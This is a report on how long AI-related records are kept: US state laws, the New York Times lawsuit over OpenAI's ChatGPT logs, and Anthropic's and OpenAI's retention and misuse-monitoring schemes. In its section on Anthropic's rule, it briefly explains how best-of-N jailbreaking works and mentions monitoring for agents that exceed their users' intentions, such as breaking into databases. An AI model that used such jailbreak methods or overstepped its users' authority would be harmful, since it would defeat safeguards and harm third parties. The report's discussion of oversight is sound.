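The employer's records should show what it told the rejected applicant about the AI tool's part in the decision, because the law requires an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome. They may also identify the version of the tool, but they might not include the applicant's score or the CV that the tool read. The law requires "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and its examples do not mention inputs or outputs. An employer could argue that it complied by sending the explanation and keeping a copy. Rejected applicants can also ask for a human review that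 considers the "available" evidence, which gives a careful employer a reason to keep the inputs. The law sets no separate retention period for them.

The two Colorado retention periods can also end years apart. Suppose a developer writes a changelog entry for a new version in February 2027, and an employer uses that version until February 2031. The developer may delete the entry in February 2030, but the employer must keep records of its last decisions with that version until February 2034. By then, the employer may be unable to find out what changed in the version unless it saved a copy of the entry.

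Some companies that build AI used in a decision have no developer duties under the act. An employer that builds a hiring tool solely for its own use is not a developer, although it still has a deployer's duties. A company is also not a developer if its language model is used in a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. In that case, the tool vendor's changelog might show the month in which the tool switched language models, but nobody had a duty under the act to keep records about the language model itself.

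Colorado's retention duties are easier to enforce than New York's. The attorney general can treat a failure to keep the records as a deceptive trade practice. A company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can still be fixed, but a deleted record usually can't be restored. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law, where they are most likely to need the records.

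### What an Illinois auditor would need

Illinois still ties record retention to the end of deployment, but mainly for one document, the audit report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must also publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

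A later investigator who doubts an auditor's judgement will want the evidence behind it as well as the audit report. According to Morrison Foerster, however, the longer retention period covers only the report. Redacted information from transparency reports has a fixed five-year period, as in New York and California. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, but it can't provide materials it no longer has.

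The framework rules suggest what those materials would be. An auditor checking whether the developer applied its own risk thresholds would need the test results and the version of the thresholds in force at the time. Dated approvals would show whether managers reviewed the risks before release or extensive internal use. The auditor would also want access logs to check the security of unreleased weights, and incident tickets and their underlying event logs to check how the developer handled incidents.

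An annual auditor can check less of the year directly when a developer deletes logs quickly. If the auditor arrives in January and the developer deletes event logs after 30 days, the auditor can examine December's logs but has to rely on documents for the other eleven months. A developer that wants a convincing audit therefore has a reason to keep at least a sample of logs for a full year, even though the audit rule sets no minimum retention period. This may be the Illinois law's more important effect on record-keeping.

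The retention period for the audit report depends on how long "the model" is deployed, but the audit covers a developer's framework, which may apply to several models. If one report covers models with different retirement dates, the safe course is to count from the last retirement.

### One model, three clocks

The states' rules are hard to compare directly because they differ in both how long records must be kept and when that period starts. This comparison therefore uses five years for all three starting points. Suppose a developer finishes a safety test report on 1 February 2027, launches the model on 1 March 2027 and retires it on 1 July 2028, after a typical 16 months of service. The last column assumes six years of service instead.

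| Start of the five years | Report may go on | If retired after 16 months | If retired after six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the record | 1 February 2032 | 3 years 7 months after retirement | 13 months before retirement |
| Launch | 1 March 2032 | 3 years 8 months after retirement | 12 months before retirement |
| End of deployment | 1 July 2033, or 1 March 2038 after six years of service | 5 years after retirement | 5 years after retirement |

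For a short-lived model, an investigator could lose about 17 months of access to the records, depending on when the retention period starts. For a long-lived model, a period that starts when the record is created or when the model launches lets the developer delete the original safety test while customers are still using the model. Only a period that starts when deployment ends guarantees that records are kept for a fixed time after retirement, however long the model was in service. Colorado's actual period is shorter than five years, and if its rule covered this report, the developer could delete it on 1 February 2030.

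Another drawback of counting the retention period from each record's creation is that the oldest records expire first. A changelog entry from the model's last week would be kept for almost five years after retirement, but the test report showing how the model behaved at launch would expire much earlier. An investigator could then read about a late change but have nothing to compare it with.

Not every record's retention period should start at the end of deployment. If it did, a conversation from the first month of a six-year service would stay on file for about eleven years, which is hard to justify when it describes someone's illness. Counting from each decision, as Colorado does for deployers, gives every applicant the same period and allows old personal data to be deleted. Counting from the end of deployment is better for test results and approvals, which remain relevant for as long as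 the model is in use.

Someone must also know when deployment ended. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines deployment as making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. Lending a retired model to outside researchers would therefore not count as deployment, and neither would continued use by the developer's own staff. New York's early draft, by contrast, counted most internal use as deployment.

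Access through other companies is harder to classify. A model that has left its developer's platform but is still sold through a cloud company probably still counts as deployed in Illinois. If a developer leaves the weights on a public download page, the five-year period may never begin. A developer that wants to rely on that period should record the date the last outside customer lost access on each platform.

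## The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting ChatGPT logs

Retention laws set minimum periods in advance, but a lawsuit can also stop a company from deleting records, even ones that no retention law covers. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. For about four and a half months in 2025, a court order in the litigation required OpenAI to save ChatGPT conversations that its users had deleted.

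The Times claims that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats passages from them to users, a behavior the parties call regurgitation. Other publishers, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis, have brought similar claims. OpenAI relies on fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission. The Times can prompt ChatGPT to see whether it repeats articles, but OpenAI says the newspaper manipulated its prompts to force such answers. Logs of real conversations are better evidence of what ordinary users received.

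### The duty to preserve evidence

In US federal courts, a company must start preserving relevant records once it knows, or should know, that they may matter to a lawsuit, even if no court has ordered it to. The publishers, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), cite two decisions by federal courts in New York, *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001) on when the duty begins and *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003) on the requirement to suspend routine deletion and impose a legal hold. A company that keeps deleting records on its usual schedule after the duty begins can face penalties, even if the schedule was lawful before.

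Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic records that a party should have preserved. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no harsher than needed to cure the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may presume, or instruct the jury to presume, that the lost records were unfavourable to that party. Deliberately destroying records can also be a crime.

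If a party disobeys a court order during discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, Rule 37(b) lets the judge bar that party from using certain evidence or treat a disputed fact as proven. The publishers argue that the rule applies even to careless disobedience. If they are right, an explicit order to preserve records makes later deletions much easier to punish.

### More than sixteen months of deletion

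Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the company's usual deletion schedule in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from the account at once and from its systems within 30 days. After 30 days, it also removes prompts and outputs from the logs of its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models.

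The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 to remind it to preserve the models' outputs, but the publishers did not ask the court for an order until January 2025. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to save only the conversations that referred to the publishers' articles. The court therefore had to choose between ordering OpenAI to save everything due for deletion and letting it save nothing.

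Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang, who handles the evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". At a hearing on 22 January, she asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise chats users wanted deleted. OpenAI's lawyers objected to a request to "preserve everything" and said many privacy laws gave users a right to deletion.

The publishers tried again in May, with new figures suggesting that OpenAI had deleted a significant number of chats. OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would save such chats without an order. On 13 May 2025, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it, so it could conflict with erasure rights under the GDPR.

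By then, more than 16 months had passed since the Times sued, about as long as a typical model stays in service. A developer could therefore have launched a model after the lawsuit and retired it before the court stopped any deletion. Because of the 30-day schedule, the order could save only chats that users had deleted since roughly mid-April 2025.

### Whether deleted chats are different

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later, arguing that the comparatively few conversations it deleted could add little to the tens of billions it was already keeping. This would be a good argument if users deleted chats at random. In her order of 16 May refusing the request, Wang (2025) repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and deletes the evidence.

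Deletion of this kind would bias any sample drawn from the surviving chats. Suppose users delete 10% of all chats, and one in 100 of the deleted chats repeats a news article, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. The true rate across all chats is 1.9 per 1,000, but a sample of surviving chats would show about 1 per 1,000. Collecting more surviving chats would not correct the error.

Nobody had shown that users' deletions followed this pattern, and people delete chats for many innocent reasons. Wang did not decide that question, or whether the burden of saving the chats was proportionate to the needs of the case. She encouraged the parties to find a way to test whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest. The court later ordered sampling to test this, and OpenAI searched its tables of recent logs for it, but the results are redacted in the publishers' public filing.

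OpenAI kept fighting the order, calling it an "unprecedented" privacy violation in a brief on 23 May, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). It then took its challenge to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who rejected it on 26 June. Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. That inference is enough to justify saving chats for a while, but it is far from proof that the deleted chats contained more copying.

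### Who was outside the order

The order's wording covered all output logs. At a hearing on 27 May, the court clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Lightcap also listed the education version and customers with zero data retention as unaffected.

| Service | Usual deletion | Covered by the order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Within 30 days after a user deletes a chat | Yes |
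| Standard API | 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide how long to keep chats; deleted ones go within 30 days | No |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never stores prompts or answers | No |

OpenAI had no logs to save for zero-retention customers. To get their prompts and answers, the court would have had to order OpenAI to start recording conversations that it had promised not to record.

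Large organisations with the right contract kept their usual privacy terms, but a person who had asked the free version about an illness could not get the chat permanently deleted. This was awkward for an order meant to capture ordinary use of ChatGPT, although ordinary users were also the most likely to read news articles through it.

### The end of the ongoing duty

On 9 October 2025, the court approved an agreement between the parties that ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan of the law firm Duane Morris, reports that the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The agreement also required preservation for certain accounts, which the parties identified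 by domain name.

Under the agreement, OpenAI has returned to its 30-day schedule for most new deletions, but a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may still be in its legal archive. Chats already there will probably be kept until the case ends. Lightcap wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the saved data, and that OpenAI would not give it to the Times or the court "at this time".

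### Twenty million conversations

While OpenAI was saving deleted chats, the parties were negotiating over which surviving chats the publishers could examine. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI proposed 20 million.

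A de-identified sample is a reasonable compromise in principle. The company selects a sample meant to represent all its conversations, removes identifying details, and lets the other side's experts search it under a court's confidentiality rules. The experts can then estimate how often something happened without seeing every conversation.

Twenty million chats are enough to estimate how often a common event occurs. If one chat in 1,000 repeated a news article, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 20,000 examples, and the random error would probably be less than 2% of the estimate. A sample of 120 million would help mainly with rare events. If ChatGPT repeated a particular article in one chat in 10 million, the publishers could expect to find two examples in the smaller sample and 12 in the larger one.

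The compromise broke down when OpenAI refused to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI objected that a plaintiff could now demand "tens of millions of conversations without first narrowing for relevance", Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. But the publishers also wanted to study how often ChatGPT invented false statements and attributed them to the newspapers. To estimate this, they needed the irrelevant chats too, because a collection of only chats about the Times can't show what share of all chats those were.

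On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample after de-identifying it. In a letter opposing OpenAI's request for reconsideration, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext". Two days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the judge that de-identifying 20 million records was technically complicated and would take until the end of the month. In an objection filed with Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited Paul Ohm's article *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), about the failure of anonymisation, which is a serious concern with long, personal chats.

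Wang refused to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI had not explained how users' privacy would be at risk with the data de-identified and confidentiality rules in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She also questioned why OpenAI had paid to de-identify the full sample if it never meant to produce it. In its updated objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate.

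Stein upheld the production order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps. Stein reasoned that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. His privacy reasoning is less convincing for the deleted chats, which OpenAI kept only because the court ordered it to.

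De-identification also caused trouble for the publishers. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December with more than 19 billion redactions, or over 1,000 per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang said OpenAI had made the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the period for gathering facts ended. The publishers say even this version hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. In future cases, the parties should agree beforehand which words must stay visible in a sample, because removing every name would also remove much of the evidence.

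### Logs from before the filter

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. All of them dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang issued a short order and said she would explain her reasons later.

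If the filter works, later logs should contain fewer copied passages than earlier ones, even if the underlying model is just as likely to copy. An investigator who had only the later logs might conclude that ChatGPT had rarely copied anything. Testing the present service would have the same problem, because the filter would block some of the answers that earlier users received. The publishers could search the earlier logs for copying that the filter now prevents, and compare the two periods to estimate the filter's effect.

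These logs survived because OpenAI had copied them for another purpose. The publishers describe collections of 78 million and 10 million de-identified chats, which together match the number in Wang's order. OpenAI employees assembled them for Project Giraffe, an internal project that tested for regurgitation, and the larger collection existed by June 2023. A copy made for engineering work can outlast the ordinary logs, but it can become evidence only if somebody knows it exists.

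OpenAI had told the court that the collections were incomplete and unrepresentative, and that the chats came from the same body of data as the 20 million sample. The first point is a fair reason to be cautious about calculating an overall rate from them. The collections also cannot fully replace the sample because, according to the publishers, they contain no answers for which ChatGPT looked up web pages. But the two sets of logs are useful for different purposes, since even an unrepresentative collection can prove that ChatGPT gave a particular answer.

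Finding the collections was also a problem. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the larger one had been on a computer set up for their inspections since April 2025. The publishers replied in their motion that this made no sense, since OpenAI had spent months objecting to handing it over. Whoever is right, the publishers' lawyers could not use the collection properly until they knew what it was. A developer that preserves logs from a retired version should also record what they contain, which version produced them, and which filters were running.

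### The sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of evidence. OpenAI denies their claims. The public version of the motion omits much of the testimony cited for the most serious allegations, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

The publishers say that after the lawsuit began, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats and virtually all of its API logs. They also say it compressed tens of billions more chats on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. The alleged destruction is more serious, because compressed chats can still be recovered, although using them as evidence is slower and more expensive. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, described in a court declaration how the company could retrieve and decompress stored chats to make a sample.

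They also accuse OpenAI of breaking the May 2025 order. By their account, Monaco testified that OpenAI considered how to comply, decided it would be difficult, and took no steps. This account is hard to reconcile with Lightcap's public statement in June 2025 that OpenAI was storing the covered chats in a separate, secure system. In the order of 16 May, Wang also noted OpenAI's assurance that it was "taking the steps it can to comply".

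The publishers' most concrete evidence comes from the sample of 20 million chats. They say OpenAI replaced over a million of the selected chats because it had deleted the originals while the order was in force. It replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. The motion describes each group as 5% of the sample and the total as over two million, but 731,402 is closer to 4%. If users deleted the original chats during summer 2025, the order required OpenAI to set them aside. Even after 26 September, OpenAI had an ordinary duty to keep chats it knew the publishers had selected as evidence.

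The last main allegation is that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search chats. Monaco stated in May 2025 that OpenAI had no mechanism for finding specific content in a large set of chats. After his second deposition in April 2026, the publishers said OpenAI had already searched collections totalling more than 80 million chats. If OpenAI could have found the chats containing news articles, the court might have ordered it to save only those, and far fewer people's deleted chats would have gone into the archive.

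Searching 80 million prepared chats is still a much smaller job than searching tens of billions or checking every chat before deletion. OpenAI's statements may have been accurate about the larger job but misleading about what it could do on a smaller scale. The judge can see the unredacted testimony and will have to decide whether the difference in scale excuses what OpenAI told the court.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying. They also want her to stop OpenAI from disputing that finding, tell the jury about it, and make OpenAI pay some of their costs. Those penalties would settle part of the case without the missing logs. Under Rule 37(e), the harshest of them require proof that OpenAI intended to deprive the publishers of evidence. The publishers also rely on Rule 37(b),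 partly because it may not require such proof.

In mid-August, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities, Moreno (2026) reports in Law360. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI called the motion an "end run around proving their case" and pointed to the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on producing evidence. The spending doesn't refute the claim that selected chats disappeared, but it counts against the idea that OpenAI simply refused to cooperate. Whitford (2026) reports in *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker* that Microsoft also opposed the motion because sanctions against OpenAI could harm Microsoft's own defence.

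Wang has already criticised some of OpenAI's conduct. She found that its lawyers' objections had obstructed Monaco's first deposition and ordered him to testify again. In February 2026 she described compliance with her May 2025 order as an "ongoing issue", and in March she put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. None of this is a finding that OpenAI broke the preservation order.

The July motion still appears to be undecided. OpenAI's public list of filings, which runs to 30 October 2026, includes no ruling on it. The list is selective, but OpenAI would probably have included a victory. On 2 November, the National Newspaper Association (2026) described the case as in its summary judgment phase, when the judge may decide some issues without a trial.

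### How a narrower order might have worked

OpenAI has the better argument about privacy. The people whose deleted chats it had to save were not part of the lawsuit, and most had probably never used ChatGPT to read a newspaper. Keeping the chats in one archive also created a security risk, even though few people were allowed to open it. OpenAI's argument about cost is harder to assess, because the public filings leave out many of its estimates and the publishers dispute what OpenAI's existing tools could do.

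The publishers have the better argument about timing. A judge can lift a hold later but can't restore deleted logs, so a broad order was defensible while nobody knew whether the deleted chats differed from the rest. It became harder to defend as the months passed, because a random sample of the chats due for deletion could have tested OpenAI's claim that they were no different. Saving one in every 1,000, for example, would have let OpenAI delete the other 999 on schedule.

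A small sample would probably miss a rare conversation that proved a particular infringement. To keep such conversations, OpenAI would have needed to save chats that matched certain text, web domains or accounts. The October 2025 agreement included a limited version of this approach, but by then OpenAI had been saving nearly everyone's deleted chats for months.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product line. AI developers should also be able to pause it by model version. After retiring a model, a developer would need to keep the search and deletion controls working for as long as it holds the model's logs. Otherwise, a later legal hold may again have to cover everything.

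## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the customers who wanted none

The order in the Times case could not preserve conversations that OpenAI had never stored for its zero-retention customers. In June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models because it wanted to search conversations with those models for misuse. Several large companies restricted their use of Claude, and by November Anthropic was letting customers keep the records themselves.

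### The rule and the reason for it

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and first covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* requires every prompt and output to be kept for 30 days, whichever company's cloud the customer uses.

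Only organisations with zero data retention had to change anything, since Anthropic already stored everyone else's conversations. To use Fable, these organisations had to turn on retention for a particular workspace, but they could keep zero retention in other workspaces with older models. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode zero-retention terms customers had already negotiated, and they could not opt out.

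Anthropic's *Covered Models* page lists the models under the rule, which by November included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Engadget reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that Anthropic decided against a similar requirement for the latest version of its Opus model.

Anthropic argues that some misuse is visible only when many requests are viewed together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets an answer. If each version had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't detect that all 300 are versions of the same request.

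Stolen accounts are a more ordinary example. A thief with a company's access key may send requests that each look normal, so the theft is detectable only as a change from the company's usual traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, reports that Anthropic had seen attackers use hijacked accounts against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

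This is good evidence for storing conversations for some time, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that the company claims to need storage for a "meaningful period of time" without defending the 30-day figure. If an attacker waited six weeks between steps, Anthropic would never have two of them on file together unless a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) had flagged an earlier one.

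### Who may read a stored conversation

Anthropic limits who can read the stored conversations, and it has reworded those limits since June. By October 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* had replaced the original help page.

| Safeguard | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Only through a "controlled access path", for example after an automated flag for potential harm |
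| Who may read it | A small set of approved reviewers | The same |
| Reviewers' tools | Tools that prevent export, copying and downloading | Not described |
| Record of access | A tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or change | The same |
| Deletion | Automatic after 30 days | The same |
| Reasons to keep it longer | A safety investigation or a legal requirement | An automated flag or a legal requirement |

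The page no longer promises that reviewers can't copy conversations, but the missing sentence about tools doesn't prove that they now can. Eligible organisations can also add encryption keys that they manage themselves, and audit logs that show when someone has accessed their data.

A later investigator could learn from the access log that a reviewer had opened a conversation, even if the conversation had since been deleted. Anthropic doesn't state on either version of the page how long it keeps this log.

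The more important change in the October wording is the new reason for keeping a conversation longer, which is that a classifier flagged it. This saves more evidence, because a classifier can flag a conversation without anyone noticing it, so nobody has to open an investigation within the 30 days. It also keeps more harmless conversations longer, since classifiers make mistakes.

Anthropic has not applied the change consistently. In November, the Covered Models page still gave a safety investigation as the reason to keep data longer, and it described 30 days as a minimum. A customer who read both pages couldn't be sure whether a flag alone was enough to keep data longer. Anthropic also doesn't say on any of these pages which person or team may open an investigation and stop the deletion.

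### What Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen did

On 14 September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict* reported that large companies doing sensitive work had begun demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of the models. Their main fear was that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, which carries a Reuters summary, describes three different responses:

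- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for zero-retention guarantees that it could never revoke, before making the models available through its own software.
- Nvidia, the chip maker, limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models for internal work.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, barred its employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.

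The account relies on unnamed sources, and none of the companies immediately responded to Reuters. If it is right, all three still used Anthropic's models but kept their most valuable material away from them.

The companies' stronger objection is that a conversation Anthropic stores can be stolen or obtained by court order, even if Anthropic never trains on it. Zero retention protects against both, at least at the provider's end. Their fear about training is weaker, because Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and the June rule didn't give it permission to start.

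Anthropic concedes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that banks, hospitals and law firms had to notify their own customers and update contracts when they added another firm trusted with sensitive data. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so a review by Anthropic's staff could cause trouble even if they found nothing wrong.

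Anthropic also lost an independent test because of the rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. When a safety rule deters outside testers, anyone who studies the model later has fewer results to use.

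Some security specialists thought the reaction was excessive. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that logging is a fundamental part of security and that companies already keep records of email and database activity. He has a fair point about the value of logs, but a company can usually decide who reads the email logs it holds, whereas under the June rule the supplier held the logs and chose the reviewers. Strand advised companies that can't accept this to run models with published weights on their own machines.

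In the same article, Steven Swift of Suzu Labs predicted that zero retention would gradually disappear, because providers cannot build adequate safeguards without logs. Anthropic, however, was already moving toward zero retention. It had admitted in its August risk report that the 30-day rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

### Customers keep the logs

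Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026, two weeks before the report about the three companies. Under EFS, a customer can store its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to build cyber weapons or the use of stolen credentials. A customer could choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys or fully automated review without the other two.

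The first customers got an early version of the zero-retention option on 23 November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports for Bloomberg that these customers must still keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Zero retention here means that Anthropic keeps nothing. The software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data. When it finds a possible problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't open the conversation.

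The customer receives the alert as a Safety Case, a report that its security team can retrieve from storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Safety Cases contain neither prompts nor responses. Leaving them out is sensible for privacy, since many people in a company may see an alert. But if the customer deletes its conversations on day 30, it may have no evidence of what caused the alert.

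Suppose the software flags a conversation from 1 March on 20 March, and the customer's security team doesn't look into it until 5 April. If the customer deletes conversations after 30 days, this one was deleted on 31 March. The customer should therefore suspend deletion as soon as a Safety Case arrives, without waiting for someone to read it. Under the June arrangement, Anthropic could suspend deletion itself, but under EFS the customer has to do it.

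A customer may also have a reason not to save a conversation. If an employee has misused the model, or an agent has broken into someone else's system, the conversation could be evidence against the customer. An outside investigator would then depend on the customer under investigation to preserve it.

Some customers use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, where the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps all the data within its environment. If the same fault appeared at forty companies, the conversations could sit in forty separate accounts, and Anthropic would have only the alerts. It could ask each company for copies, but it couldn't search all the conversations for a pattern its software had missed.

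Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Anthropic may change or withdraw this arrangement, for example after misuse, so it is not the irrevocable guarantee that Palantir reportedly wanted. It also leaves a gap in the record for any month when such a customer kept no copies itself.

### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI had announced its approach in August, a day before the first reports of Anthropic's plan. OpenAI offers zero retention to approved business customers, even for its most advanced models. It also described Private Safety Processing, software that is meant to detect misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The software would scan data stored on the customer's servers, or data stored on OpenAI's servers and encrypted with keys that OpenAI says its staff don't have. OpenAI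 would learn only the type of activity the software found.

The two designs look similar, and both depend on software that can read what the companies' employees can't. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit. Metz reports that OpenAI has also begun early tests of what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while a model processes them. That would protect privacy even more, but leave OpenAI with less to examine after an incident.

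Neither company has said whether a plaintiff suing it could obtain logs its customers hold. In US federal courts, a party may have to produce records it controls even if someone else stores them. Anthropic could reply that it can't open the files, and a plaintiff could ask the customers for them directly. If the publishers in the Times case had needed to do that, they would have had to approach thousands of companies, and each company would have had to preserve its logs in time.

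### Two years for flagged content, seven for scores

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists some business customer records that the company can keep for much longer than 30 days. If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the company's usage policy, Anthropic may keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for the chat for up to seven years. When a customer sends feedback, such as a thumbs-down, Anthropic keeps the related data for five years.

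A long retention period is easier to justify for scores than for conversations, because a score reveals much less about the person who typed the prompt. But the text could be gone for the last five of the seven years that the score is kept. An investigator could then see that a classifier had judged a chat dangerous in 2027 but couldn't check whether the classifier was right. If Anthropic later found a fault in the classifier, it couldn't rescore the chat.

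Anthropic's earlier policy, *How long do you store personal data?*, did not limit the seven-year period for keeping scores to flagged chats. Scores from all chats would let an investigator check whether a new model version had produced more borderline conversations than the old one. If Anthropic keeps only the scores of flagged chats, the investigator can count the flags but can't see the chats that fell just below the threshold.

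### Thirty days after retirement

The dates below are the latest on which each record would still exist under the normal periods for an API customer subject to the standard retention rule. They assume that Anthropic retires Fable 5 on 9 October 2027, after a typical 16 months.

| Record | From the first day, 9 June 2026 | From the last day, 9 October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and outputs | 9 July 2026 | 8 November 2027 |
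| Flagged prompts and outputs | 9 June 2028 | 9 October 2029 |
| Data linked to customer feedback | 9 June 2031 | 9 October 2032 |
| Classification scores of flagged chats | 9 June 2033 | 9 October 2034 |

Ordinary conversations from the model's first day would be deleted 15 months before it retired. Some would last longer because customers of Claude's workplace apps can keep their chats until they delete them. A company that built a CV-screening tool on Fable would also need to keep its own logs to meet the EU's six-month minimum, once that rule applies.

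Thirty days of logs is not enough for studying the model itself. Looking for a stolen key requires recent traffic, but comparing a model's advice before and after an update may require logs from a year earlier.

The flagged conversations can't fill this gap, because Anthropic's classifiers determine which conversations are kept. A chat in which Fable told a patient the wrong dose of a common medicine breaks no usage policy, so it would probably be deleted on schedule. Besides misconduct by customers, EFS monitors for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by breaking into a database. But it can preserve records of only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought to look for.

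Anthropic's own experience shows how useful older transcripts can be. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate its models' answers used them without the filters that block dangerous biological requests, in 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is reports that the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording flags, so there was no list of suspicious chats to check.

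Anthropic could look back only because it had kept transcripts. It searched them with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 62 that weren't part of deliberate safety testing. The company found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62, though the search could have missed something. If a 30-day limit had applied to the transcripts, a review starting on the day the gap closed would have covered only about one of the eleven months.

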